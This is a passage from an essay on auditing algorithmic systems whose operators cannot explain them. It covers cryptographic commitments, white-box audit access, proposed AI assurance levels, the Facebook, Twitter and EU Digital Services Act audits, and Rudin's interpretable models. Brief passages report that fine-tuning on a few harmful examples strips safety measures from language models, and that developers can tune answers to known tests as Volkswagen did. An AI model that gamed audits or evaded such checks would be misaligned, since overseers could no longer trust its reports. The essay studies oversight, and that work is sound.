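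Publishing the rule can do damage. Tax cheats could learn what triggers an inspection, and a lender may have a legitimate interest in keeping its formula from competitors. Publication also wouldn't prove that the bank had used the published rule on this borrower. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose using two cryptographic tools.

One of them, the cryptographic commitment, works like a sealed envelope. In a simple version, the bank takes the file that contains its rule, adds a long random number called the opening key, and runs both through a standard function that produces a short string of characters:

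commitment = f(rule, key)

The bank publishes the string and keeps the rule and the key secret. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the rule. The bank can't quietly swap the rule, because it is practically impossible to find a different file and key that give the same string. If a court later orders the bank to hand over the rule and the key, the court can redo the calculation and check that the result matches the published string.

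The other tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to him. His friend says that they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks her whether he did. If the colours differ, she always gets it right, but if she is bluffing, she gets it right only half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of a successful bluff is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. He is now confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red. Cryptographers can use similar random challenges to check a calculation on secret data.

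A bank could combine the two tools like this:

1. Before it accepts any applications, it makes a commitment to its scoring rule (call this A) and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. When a customer applies, it makes a commitment to her data (B) and another to its decision (C).
3. It gives her a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the data in B produces the decision in C.
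4. She checks the proof, and also checks that A is the same for her as for everyone else.
5. If she challenges the decision, a court can order the bank to open the commitments.

A dishonest bank might refuse to open them or claim to have lost the key. The court would then know that the bank had misbehaved, though not how, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst about the missing file. A proof can also cover some properties of the rule itself. For example, to show that gender makes no difference to a credit score, the software can calculate each score again with the gender reversed, and the bank can prove that the two scores match.

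Kroll and colleagues apply this approach to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers permanent residence to 50,000 people a year. Some applicants suspect that the government picks its favourites, and winners may face reprisals from people who assume they have secretly helped the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors produced wrong results. Outsiders could not have reproduced the draw even with the source code, because the software took fresh random numbers from the computer each time. Kroll and colleagues propose generating all of these numbers from a single starting value, which independent organisations or the applicants would help to choose. The State Department would then commit to its software and to the applications, and prove that together they gave the announced result. The department could still cheat by entering invented applicants and giving their places to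 real people. This is harder to rule out, though research on secure voting offers some methods.

In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023), Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues see uses for such proofs in other situations where disclosure does harm. Regulators, for instance, are expected to reveal their own algorithms, which companies could then learn to evade.

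A company can prove which rule it used without anyone understanding the rule. A trained neural network is a file, so a bank can commit to it. Kroll and colleagues are more cautious about showing that a learned model follows the right policy. Since no person wrote the model's rule, auditors have no specification to compare it with, and policymakers have to decide which properties it should have. Automated A/B testing fits the scheme even less well, because the company deliberately treats users differently and changes the baseline whenever a variant wins. The company could commit to each new version and prove that it assigned users at random, which would rule out favouritism, but favouritism wasn't what worried X-corp's employees.

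The obvious objection, which Kroll and colleagues raise, is that a company can apply a bad rule with perfect consistency. The file-sharing service could prove that version B applied the same rule to every recipient, and recipients would still lose their files. It could also prove that B had a desirable property, but only if someone had first thought of that property. Outcome audits, too, can check only for properties someone has thought of.

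Kroll and colleagues make a better point for the rival view in a footnote. They accept that people can't interpret some learned systems, but argue that choosing such a system over one that people can interpret and govern is itself a design decision. X-corp's managers may not know why a particular setting won, but they can still explain why they put an opaque system in charge of their users and what they did to check on it. A regulator can then decide whether their reasons and checks were good enough.

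### Letting auditors look inside

If a company's staff can't explain its model, outside experts could try to explain it themselves, but they would need to see more than its outputs. Kroll and colleagues rank testing from the outside as the weakest way of understanding software. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that outputs alone are not enough for auditing AI.

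Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values to what black-box access provides. White-box access covers all of them, including the parameters, and lets the auditor train the model further. Casper and colleagues also use "outside-the-box access" for information about how the company built and uses the system, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

Critics of black-box audits mainly object that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try more than a tiny fraction. Auditors look where they expect trouble, so they tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs cause. They also can't test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, much as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Asking a language model to explain its decisions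 doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached them.

White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for failures. They can calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of an input would change the output, and use them to look for inputs that make the model fail. Auditors without this access have to keep guessing. Auditors with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. An auditor who could only ask the model questions might never find out that the dangerous abilities were still there.

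They also give an example of what an auditor might learn from a model's internal values. Suppose the worry is that a chatbot panders to people's politics. An auditor with black-box access can hold many conversations as a liberal and as a conservative and compare the answers, but the next conversation might always turn out differently. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal values. If the classifier fails, that would be much stronger evidence against pandering, because the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so has nothing to pander to. However, a capable model may well represent something so useful, and then the auditor has learned only that pandering is possible and has to go back to comparing answers.

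Companies have their own reasons for preferring black-box audits. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur are more sympathetic to black-box audits, partly because deeper access brings its own risks. But they defend black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leave open when auditors need more, which is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say.

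The main risk is that an auditor leaks a valuable model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the company's servers without being able to copy the parameters, or having them work on site. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues also say that a company's own employees may be a bigger danger than its auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

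### What auditors take on trust

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions of an audit. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and has to take less on trust.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they take on trust | Feasible when? (estimates from January 2026) |
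|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months, black-box access to one system, a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months, grey-box access, safety records, interviews across several departments | That the samples they check are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years, white-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
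| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible when the proposal came out, and Brundage and colleagues set dates for them by assuming that significant investment would begin soon. They recommended Level 1 as the minimum for these companies and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, run from $300,000–$600,000 for a Level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for Levels 3 and 4.

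The levels differ most clearly in the conclusions an auditor could sign. At Level 1, an auditor might report that it tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At Level 2, the auditor could confirm that it repeated the company's own safety tests and checked that the company followed its release procedure. At Level 3, the auditor could state that the company had done no large training runs in secret. Level 4 is meant for situations as serious as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

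Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. The auditors may check a safe public chatbot while staff use a riskier version internally, or the company may change a filter the week after the audit. Harmless parts may also become dangerous in combination. For example, a model that refuses bad requests in a simple chat might still do harm as part of a larger system that can use other software.

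Most of the scale measures how well an audit would stand up to a company that hides things. Ignorance is a different problem, because a company could show auditors every record it has and still not know why its model behaves as it does. Level 3 does include extensive research by the auditors into how the models work. If that research succeeded, the auditors would understand the system better than the staff did, and an audit could succeed without meeting Critch and Russell's condition. But the company's engineers could presumably use the auditors' methods too, and would have little excuse for not doing so.

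Critch and Russell have a more practical reply, which is that auditors with full access to a model still depend on people and paperwork. Casper and colleagues say that setting up a fine-tuning test from scratch can take weeks or months of trial and error, and that having the developer's own code and settings would save that time. Every level of the scale involves documents and interviews. To judge how far to believe a document, an auditor has to know who is responsible for what and what incentives its writers had. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a method that its authors have used for New York City's audits of hiring tools. Even an audit like this, which is mainly about outcomes, can start with the auditor interviewing staff or sending them a questionnaire, before the company submits evidence that it meets each of the criteria.

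When auditors talk to staff, they mostly ask who approved a release, how the company ran its tests, and whether people follow the written policy. An engineer can answer these questions without knowing why the model ranks one applicant above another. As in financial auditing, then, staff have to understand only what they themselves did, which is less than Critch and Russell ask for.

### Oversight that need not wait for research

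In his 2020 essay, Critch argued that interpretability research makes it harder for companies to dismiss demands for oversight as impossible. A commenter who had once worked for a maker of medical equipment replied that oversight doesn't depend on such research. A company that wants to sell medical equipment, including diagnostic equipment that contains AI, must document every step of development and quality assurance. The regulator can audit these records and keep the product off the market if the process isn't good enough. The commenter wrote that governments could apply the same rules to any powerful AI system that deals with the public, without any technical innovation. The commenter therefore ranked research on interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did, at least as a way to prevent catastrophes.

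This is probably the most powerful objection to Critch and Russell, because it shifts the burden of proof to the company. X-corp escaped accountability because the auditors needed conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, which its opaque system didn't supply. If X-corp had needed a regulator's permission to run the system, the same opacity would have counted against it. Its managers would have had to show that the testing was safe, whether by understanding it, measuring its effects on users or replacing it with something simpler.

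The regulator would still have to decide what counts as showing that, and Volkswagen's cars also passed the official tests. Medical equipment at least has a stated purpose and patients whose health doctors can check. X-corp could accurately document that it had run thousands of tests and kept the versions that attracted the most users. Unless the rules also required it to track how those users were doing, the regulator could review all the documents and approve the system.

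## Whether audits fail when a company cannot explain its system

In the fictional case of X-corp, auditors find no fault because they can't make sense of the company's system. Courts and auditors have put similar questions to real technology companies, and some of those inquiries also failed. That alone doesn't prove Critch and Russell right, because an inquiry can fail for at least three reasons. The staff may not know the answer, they may know it and withhold it, or the auditor may never have asked. Only ignorance among the staff supports the premise that an audit needs people who understand the system, since a secretive company or a timid auditor could ruin an audit of even a simple system that the staff fully understand.

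Outsiders often struggle to tell which of these happened, because an engineer who doesn't know the answer can sound much like one whose lawyer has told her to say little.

### Facebook's 55 subsystems

The best-known case of staff ignorance comes from a lawsuit that users brought against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected data on millions of them without their consent. The court ordered Facebook to hand over the data it had collected about the plaintiffs. According to The Intercept, the company produced mostly what any user can get from its "Download Your Information" tool and argued that everything else was outside the case. In 2020 the judge ruled that this was not enough. The two sides kept arguing about what Facebook had to produce, so the court appointed a neutral expert, Daniel Garrie, to resolve the dispute.

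At a hearing in March 2022, Garrie tried to find out where personal data might be stored in about 55 of Facebook's internal systems. He questioned Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, and Steven Elia, a software engineering manager, who had both worked at Facebook since 2011, according to Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data*. Zarashaw said he didn't believe any single person could answer, and that tracking down all the data linked to one account would take several teams on the advertising side alone. Garrie assumed someone must have a diagram, but Zarashaw told him that Facebook's engineers rarely made such documents and that the code often served as its own design document. He added that this had terrified him too when he joined. When Garrie asked how to find out which systems held data that Facebook's software had inferred about people, Zarashaw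 said he didn't know.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that nobody should be surprised if one engineer can't say where every piece of data is. This is a fair point, because the premise is about what a company's staff know between them. Zarashaw himself thought that a large team effort could produce an answer, so the knowledge was available, but nobody had done the work to gather it.

There is some reason to think the ignorance was real, because Facebook employees had described it in a 2021 internal document, later leaked, that they wrote for colleagues rather than a judge. They wrote that the company lacked adequate "control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it couldn't confidently promise outsiders that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose. They compared the data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake.

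But Facebook had also spent years resisting disclosure. Meta agreed in December 2022 to pay $725 million to settle the case, and two months later the judge ordered the company and its lawyers to pay about $925,000 for obstructing the plaintiffs' requests for evidence. Neither the staff's lack of knowledge nor the company's unwillingness to disclose got Facebook out of the lawsuit.

The hearing supports Critch and Russell's demand for legible records much better than their demand for interpretable AI, because it concerned how data moved through ordinary software, not a learned model. People had written that software, and other people could have read it, given enough time. Even if Facebook had replaced every neural network with a short list of rules, Garrie would still have had no diagram.

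### Twitter's study of its own timeline

A study that Twitter published in 2021 does concern a learned model, and here the staff said openly that they didn't know the cause of what they had found. When Twitter began to rank its timeline by algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the old feed, which simply showed the newest posts first. By the time of the study, this group included nearly two million accounts that were active every day. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Ferenc Huszár, Sofia Ira Ktena and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, used it to measure how much the ranking helped different politicians:

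amplification = (reach in ranked feeds ÷ reach in newest-first feeds) − 1

Reach here is the share of users in each group who saw the politicians' posts. Amplification of 0% means the ranking makes no difference to reach, and 100% means the ranking doubles it. In Britain, amplification was 176% for Conservative politicians and 112% for Labour ones. The ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied.

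Twitter's researchers could not say why the ranking favoured politicians on the right. Those politicians may have written posts that drew more replies, which the model favoured, or their followers may have used the site differently. Comparing two averages can't separate these explanations, as with the file-sharing service's version B. But the researchers could test some ideas without examining how the model worked. They found no evidence that the ranking favoured the far left and far right over moderates, as many people had suspected.

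This is decent evidence that people can discover a politically important effect of a system that nobody understands. It doesn't show that outsiders can do so alone, since only Twitter could withhold the ranking from two million accounts. It also didn't hold Twitter to account, because no outside body was asking the questions. A regulator who wanted Twitter to fix the imbalance would have needed to know the cause, at least to decide whether the model was at fault.

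### What auditors may demand in Europe

The largest body of evidence comes from audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The first round of reports, published in late 2024, covered 19 services, and the second, a year later, covered 23.

On paper, these auditors have much stronger powers than X-corp's. Under Article 37 of the Act, quoted in BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, a platform must give them access to all relevant data and premises, answer their oral or written questions, and not hamper the audit. Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that this data includes data about algorithms. The detailed rules also tell auditors to analyse algorithmic systems and to run tests wherever they still have reasonable doubts. Interviews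 count as evidence alongside documents and tests, according to the text of those rules on Eurlexa.

Article 27 comes close to requiring staff understanding. A platform must tell users, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system (the software that chooses what to show them), including which criteria matter most and why. A company could hardly do this honestly if nobody there knew what its model relied on. The platform must also let users switch between any versions of the feed it offers, and Article 38 requires at least one version that doesn't use profiling.

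For each obligation the auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. The overall opinions are therefore nearly all bad and don't reveal much. In 2025, 19 of the 23 were negative, one was positive and one was positive with comments, while Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. The opinions on single obligations are more informative. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), they came out like this:

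| Opinions on single obligations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative, recommender systems only | 13% to 25%, depending on the provision | 0% |

KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. Counts of audit results also differ between sources. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists no partly compliant obligations for the social network X in 2024, although X's auditor marked quite a few as positive with comments.

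The big platforms run their recommender systems on large learned models, so if opaque models made audits fail, the failures should appear there. Yet by 2025 no auditor gave a negative opinion on these systems. Either the platforms had learned within a year to explain their models, or the audits did not test whether they could. The second explanation is more likely, because KPMG itself reports that many platforms still give too little detail about how they weigh and prioritise the various parameters.

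The third round, due in late 2026, has a wider scope. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists the additions, including a code of conduct on disinformation for the companies that signed it and new rules on giving approved researchers access to data that isn't public. None of the additions requires a platform's staff to understand its models better. The access rules may matter more for the rival view, because they could let outsiders measure effects that only the company could measure before.

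### How auditors tested recommender systems

The auditors of 2024 had the same law in front of them and did very different things with it. This is how they checked whether users could really control their feeds:

| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor did |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Facebook, Instagram | EY | Looked at the service and confirmed that the options were there and easy to reach |
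| Pinterest | EY | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat | EY | Took a sample of recommender systems and checked that the company had tested and approved them under its own policies |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not determine whether the options had worked properly all year, for lack of evidence about every change to the system |
| X | FTI Consulting | Read documentation, interviewed staff and compared what they said with the interface |

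Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, considers YouTube's audit the most robust of these, since EY seems to have checked what the system did. This check was a small outcome audit, and it didn't require anyone to explain the model. But EY published no figure for how much the recommendations changed, so an option that replaced one video in a hundred could have passed.

In *Beyond the Checkbox* (January 2026), Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues compared the 2024 audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They chose three sets of rules for which only a technical check could really establish compliance: users' control over recommendations, the ban on profiling minors for advertising, and the ban on targeting adverts with sensitive data. For each platform, they recorded what the auditor claimed to have done and what evidence it cited. They found inconsistent methods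 and little technical depth. EY wrote that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no accuracy figures. On Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted whatever age users had entered. Auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence tended to reach less favourable conclusions about the platform than those who made claims without showing evidence, which gives future auditors an incentive not to admit such limits.

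Solarova and colleagues examined only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. They also favour a remedy that they work on themselves, software that poses as users and records what the platform shows them. Still, Chapman and Zornetta reached similar conclusions from wider sets of reports. Zornetta found that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents and did limited independent testing.

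It can be a mistake to rely on the company's account of its system. Solarova and colleagues cite research that used test accounts to examine TikTok's feature for telling users why they are seeing a video. The feature gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who asked TikTok for its explanations would have received many false ones.

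### Questions the auditors did not ask

The main problem in most of these audits seems to be that nobody asked the company to explain its system. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any form of assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", a general disclaimer that Holznagel calls a white flag. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry the biases of the people who programmed them. Holznagel reasonably replies that this is a reason to test them. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

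Critch and Russell could read the disclaimers differently. The law requires "reasonable assurance", so the auditor must confirm that something is right, not merely report having seen nothing wrong. An auditor who expects no engineer to be able to explain a model might sensibly decline in advance to vouch for it. The disclaimers could then be an honest equivalent of a financial auditor's refusal to give a clean opinion. But the accounting firms used much the same wording for one company after another, so the wording is very weak evidence of what any company's staff knew.

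Other gaps had nothing to do with whether staff understood the system. Campaigners complained that when users turned profiling off on Facebook and Instagram, the setting didn't last. EY could have checked this on a phone, but didn't mention it. EY also gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, the ones most in dispute, because the European Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. In the same report, EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully with its requests about the investigations.

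### Two audits of one feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the most useful case because two firms audited the same obligations a year apart. FTI Consulting did the first audit and asked harder questions than most of its competitors. Its report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), contains examples of all three kinds of failure.

The most important gap concerns how much each parameter matters. X ranks posts in a light stage and a heavy stage. FTI could name the most important criteria for light ranking: how much users have engaged with the post, how much the viewer has engaged with its author, and how credible the author is. It could not name them for heavy ranking, because the system does not assign a weight to each parameter. FTI added that, given the type of model, a parameter's importance might not stay constant.

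Critch and Russell worry about roughly this situation. Unlike the bank's short scoring formula, a neural network doesn't show how much each input counts. Engineers can estimate this, for example by removing an input and seeing how much the rankings change, but someone has to do the analysis. FTI asked X for any analysis it had done of the importance of its parameters, and X did not provide any.

The published report doesn't show whether the analysis existed. Either X's staff knew what the feed mainly responds to and didn't disclose it, or X was running a feed for hundreds of millions of people without having worked that out. The second case would be the closest real match to X-corp.

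Even so, this audit ended differently from X-corp's. FTI gave a negative opinion because the law requires the platform to explain itself and X hadn't done so. This part of the audit succeeded as a check against stated criteria, regardless of what the staff knew, but it achieved hardly anything toward the harder goal of finding out what the feed does to people and why.

Elsewhere in its report on X, FTI describes evidence that the company had but did not fully share. X treated some information as commercially or legally privileged, which reduced what the auditors could collect. They saw only a small sample of the list of terms that X blocks advertisers from using to target people. X also told them that it had assessed its data practices separately, but FTI never saw that assessment. FTI cut back its planned tests on the main parameters of the recommender system because it couldn't get enough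 time with the experts at X who were supposed to inform the testers, so whatever those experts understood was of limited use to the audit.

FTI was sometimes easy to satisfy. It concluded that X was prepared to explain the design and logic of its algorithms to regulators, though no regulator had yet asked and X had just failed to explain part of them to FTI. Zornetta also recounts that FTI, after reviewing internal processes, found that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had accused X of failing to do so. In that case X's staff did explain what the company did, and their explanation seems to have made the audit less reliable.

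BDO audited X the following year and gave a positive opinion on the same question of relative importance. BDO describes asking X, which said its public documentation explained which criteria matter most and why, and then checking that it did. X may well have improved the page after FTI's criticism, so the change of opinion isn't necessarily wrong. But BDO doesn't mention asking for any analysis of the model or comparing the page with how the system behaves. A page that gave plausible but mistaken reasons would have passed both steps, and BDO could not have learned from them whether X's engineers understood the heavy ranking any better in 2025 than in 2024.

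Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that only X and AliExpress changed auditors among the 19 services with two rounds of reports. X's previous auditor, FTI, was the only auditor in 2024 to give negative opinions on how a platform assesses and reduces the risks it poses to society. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those risks because, X said, the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with them. X then hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold judgement in many cases where the Commission has an open investigation. BDO gave no opinion on ten obligations, including most of those on risk.

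Albert suspects that X replaced an inconvenient auditor with one it expected to be more deferential. He concedes that the Act doesn't require a company to keep the same auditor and that other EU rules require companies to change auditors. X's motive is hard to prove either way, but the possibility matters for Critch and Russell's hope that the threat of an audit will motivate indifferent managers. If a company can choose, pay and replace its auditor, making its models easier to understand won't make that threat much more serious.

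The Commission, which companies can't replace, has done more. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included a badly incomplete public archive of adverts. Officials could establish that the archive was incomplete by looking at it, without anyone explaining how the feed ranks posts. Two years after opening the investigation, the Commission had not yet decided whether X was properly managing the risks of its recommender system. The delay fits Critch and Russell's view that opaque systems are harder to hold to account, though Albert attributes it to vague legal duties and fear of a political backlash from the United States.

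### What would settle the question

None of these cases clearly shows an audit failing because nobody at the company understood a learned model. X's heavy ranking may be one, but only people at X know whether it is. The premise could still be true, since the European audits are also weak evidence against it. Auditors who rarely ask how a model reaches its decisions will rarely discover that the staff can't explain them.

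When a company fails to provide an analysis, the auditor could require a manager to sign a statement for the report, saying either that the analysis doesn't exist or that the company is withholding it. With a few dozen such statements a year, anyone could count how often staff really don't know. Managers could lie, but a false signed statement is riskier for them than an unanswered request.

Comparing companies that use simple, readable systems with companies that use neural networks would also be useful, but the opinions in the current reports are too erratic for this. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in 2024, and in 2025 it had the highest share of negative opinions, according to KPMG. Neither its systems nor its staff's understanding of them is likely to have changed that much in a year. Auditors would have to agree on what to test and how before such a comparison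 could be made.

An experiment would provide the cleanest evidence. A platform could build test copies of its recommender system and train a different harmful behavior into each, such as showing more diet videos to teenagers who have just searched for help with an eating disorder. One group of auditors could question engineers who had studied the copy and understood the behavior. Another group would get the same data, test accounts and time, but could question only engineers who had never looked into how the copy made decisions. If both groups found about as many of the planted harms, that would be strong evidence against the premise. If the auditors without informed engineers found the harms that a standard checklist covers but missed the unusual ones, Critch and Russell would be right about the harms that worry them most, and outcome audits would be enough for the rest.

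## Whether simpler models can do the job and be understood

X-corp's defenders could also have made the excuse that a system people could follow might do its job worse. Critch and Russell think the loss in performance may be very small. If they are right, a company that runs a black box often didn't need one, and an auditor can ask why it chose one. But if the loss is large, requiring readable systems could leave companies and their users with much worse ones. Even a readable system doesn't help an auditor much unless the people who read it understand it.

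### Rudin's case for building readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any explanation that accompanies a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. The person reading the explanation can't tell where it goes wrong.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores. Because that formula relied on race, ProPublica accused COMPAS of relying on race too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that handles them differently from COMPAS could rely on race and still imitate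 the scores well. An outside auditor could easily make the same mistake with any secret or complex system. An auditor who had the real formula could check whether it included race.

Complexity also causes ordinary errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of the entries are wrong, only about 27% of forms (0.99¹³⁰) will have no errors. COMPAS scores also don't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to.

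She compares COMPAS with a list of three rules, followed by a default:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the list makes both kinds of error, false alarms and missed arrests, about as often as COMPAS does. It looks like something a police officer might have jotted down, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the list with the lowest total of

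share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search took less than a minute, though problems of this type can be extremely hard to solve.

This comparison doesn't show how simple rules fare against the best machine learning, because COMPAS isn't a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks that people could read it if the company published it. The comparison does show that the courts gained no accuracy over the three rules by using a secret tool.

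Credit scoring provides a better test. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report how several kinds of model did on the same data:

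| Model | Correct predictions on new cases |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | 73.8% |

Each figure varied by about two percentage points from one test sample to another, so the interpretable model's lead may be due to chance. But the neural network has no advantage here. Even a single decision tree with seven possible endings got about 72% right.

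Readable models can even improve accuracy in the long run, according to Rudin. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records going back to the 1890s. With the data held fixed, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the results, then finding and fixing problems in the data, and their most accurate models ended up being simple.

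According to Rudin, companies don't use simple models more often because the models take effort to build, too few analysts know how to build them, and it is hard to charge customers for three rules that they could easily copy.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

A few successes could be luck or careful selection, so it would help to know why simple models do well. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, formalized the idea mathematically. Critch and Russell rely on an earlier version of this work.

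Start with all the models under consideration, and a loss that measures how wrong each one is on the data. Then choose a tolerance, θ:

Rashomon set = all models whose loss is at most the lowest loss + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set ÷ size of the whole collection

For example, if the best model gets 28% of cases wrong and θ is five percentage points, the Rashomon set contains every model that gets at most 33% wrong.

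If the set is large, some of its members may be simple. Suppose that 1% of all models are accurate in this sense and that the simple ones are 500 models picked at random. Each has a 99% chance of being inaccurate, so the chance that none of them is accurate is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Semenova and colleagues do a similar calculation and find that with 1,000 simple models, a Rashomon ratio of 0.53% is enough to be 99% sure that at least one is accurate, and with 100,000 simple models, 0.0053% is enough.

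The random draw is artificial, as they say. Simple models used in practice resemble one another because they use few variables and combine them in a few standard ways, so when one fails, the others may fail for the same reason. Suppose that an outcome depends on whether a person has answered "yes" to an odd number of 20 questions, and that every pattern of answers is equally common. Any rule that looks at only five answers does no better than a coin toss, and having 500 such rules doesn't help.

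Semenova and colleagues therefore replace the random draw with two more realistic conditions:

1. Models that make similar predictions have similar losses. If two models are a distance δ apart, their losses differ by at most K × δ, where K is some fixed number.
2. Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ.

The Rashomon set can be pictured as a region packed with as many balls of radius δ as will fit without overlapping. The model at the centre of each ball has a simple neighbour inside that ball. The region therefore contains at least as many accurate simple models as balls, and a bigger region has room for more.

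The argument depends mainly on the second condition. If the most accurate model has a simple neighbour, then by the first condition the neighbour's loss is at most K × δ higher. If δ is small, this simple model is nearly as good, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. A large set only adds more such models. The question is then whether good complex models do have simple neighbours, which depends on the data. Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that decision trees can approximate practically any function. That is true if the trees can be any size, but a person can't follow a tree with thousands of branches. They add that small trees can often replace larger ones, which is the claim that needs evidence.

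### What happened on real data

Semenova and colleagues looked for that evidence in 38 public data sets, each set up as a choice between two answers. They trained two fairly simple kinds of model (logistic regression and single decision trees) and three complex kinds on each data set. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled hundreds of thousands of decision trees, each up to seven questions deep, and calculated the share that came within five percentage points of the best result.

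Where the ratio was largest, all five kinds of model performed within about five points of one another, and they did about as well on new cases as on the ones they were trained on. None of the 38 data sets had both a large ratio and big differences in performance. When the ratio was small, performance varied widely between algorithms on two data sets, Monks-2 and Eye State, but every algorithm did well on others.

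However, the "large" ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that ratio, the chance of finding even one accurate model among 1,000 random ones would be about 1 in 10³⁶. Simple models still did well on these data sets, so they must be far more likely to be accurate than a random tree. The random-draw calculation therefore does not explain their success.

The tolerance of five percentage points is also generous. In the fictional file-sharing service, version B beat version A by 1.2 points, and the company switched to it at once. Sign-up rates and prediction accuracy are different measures, but a company that runs thousands of tests to gain fractions of a point is unlikely to consider a model five points worse to be equally good.

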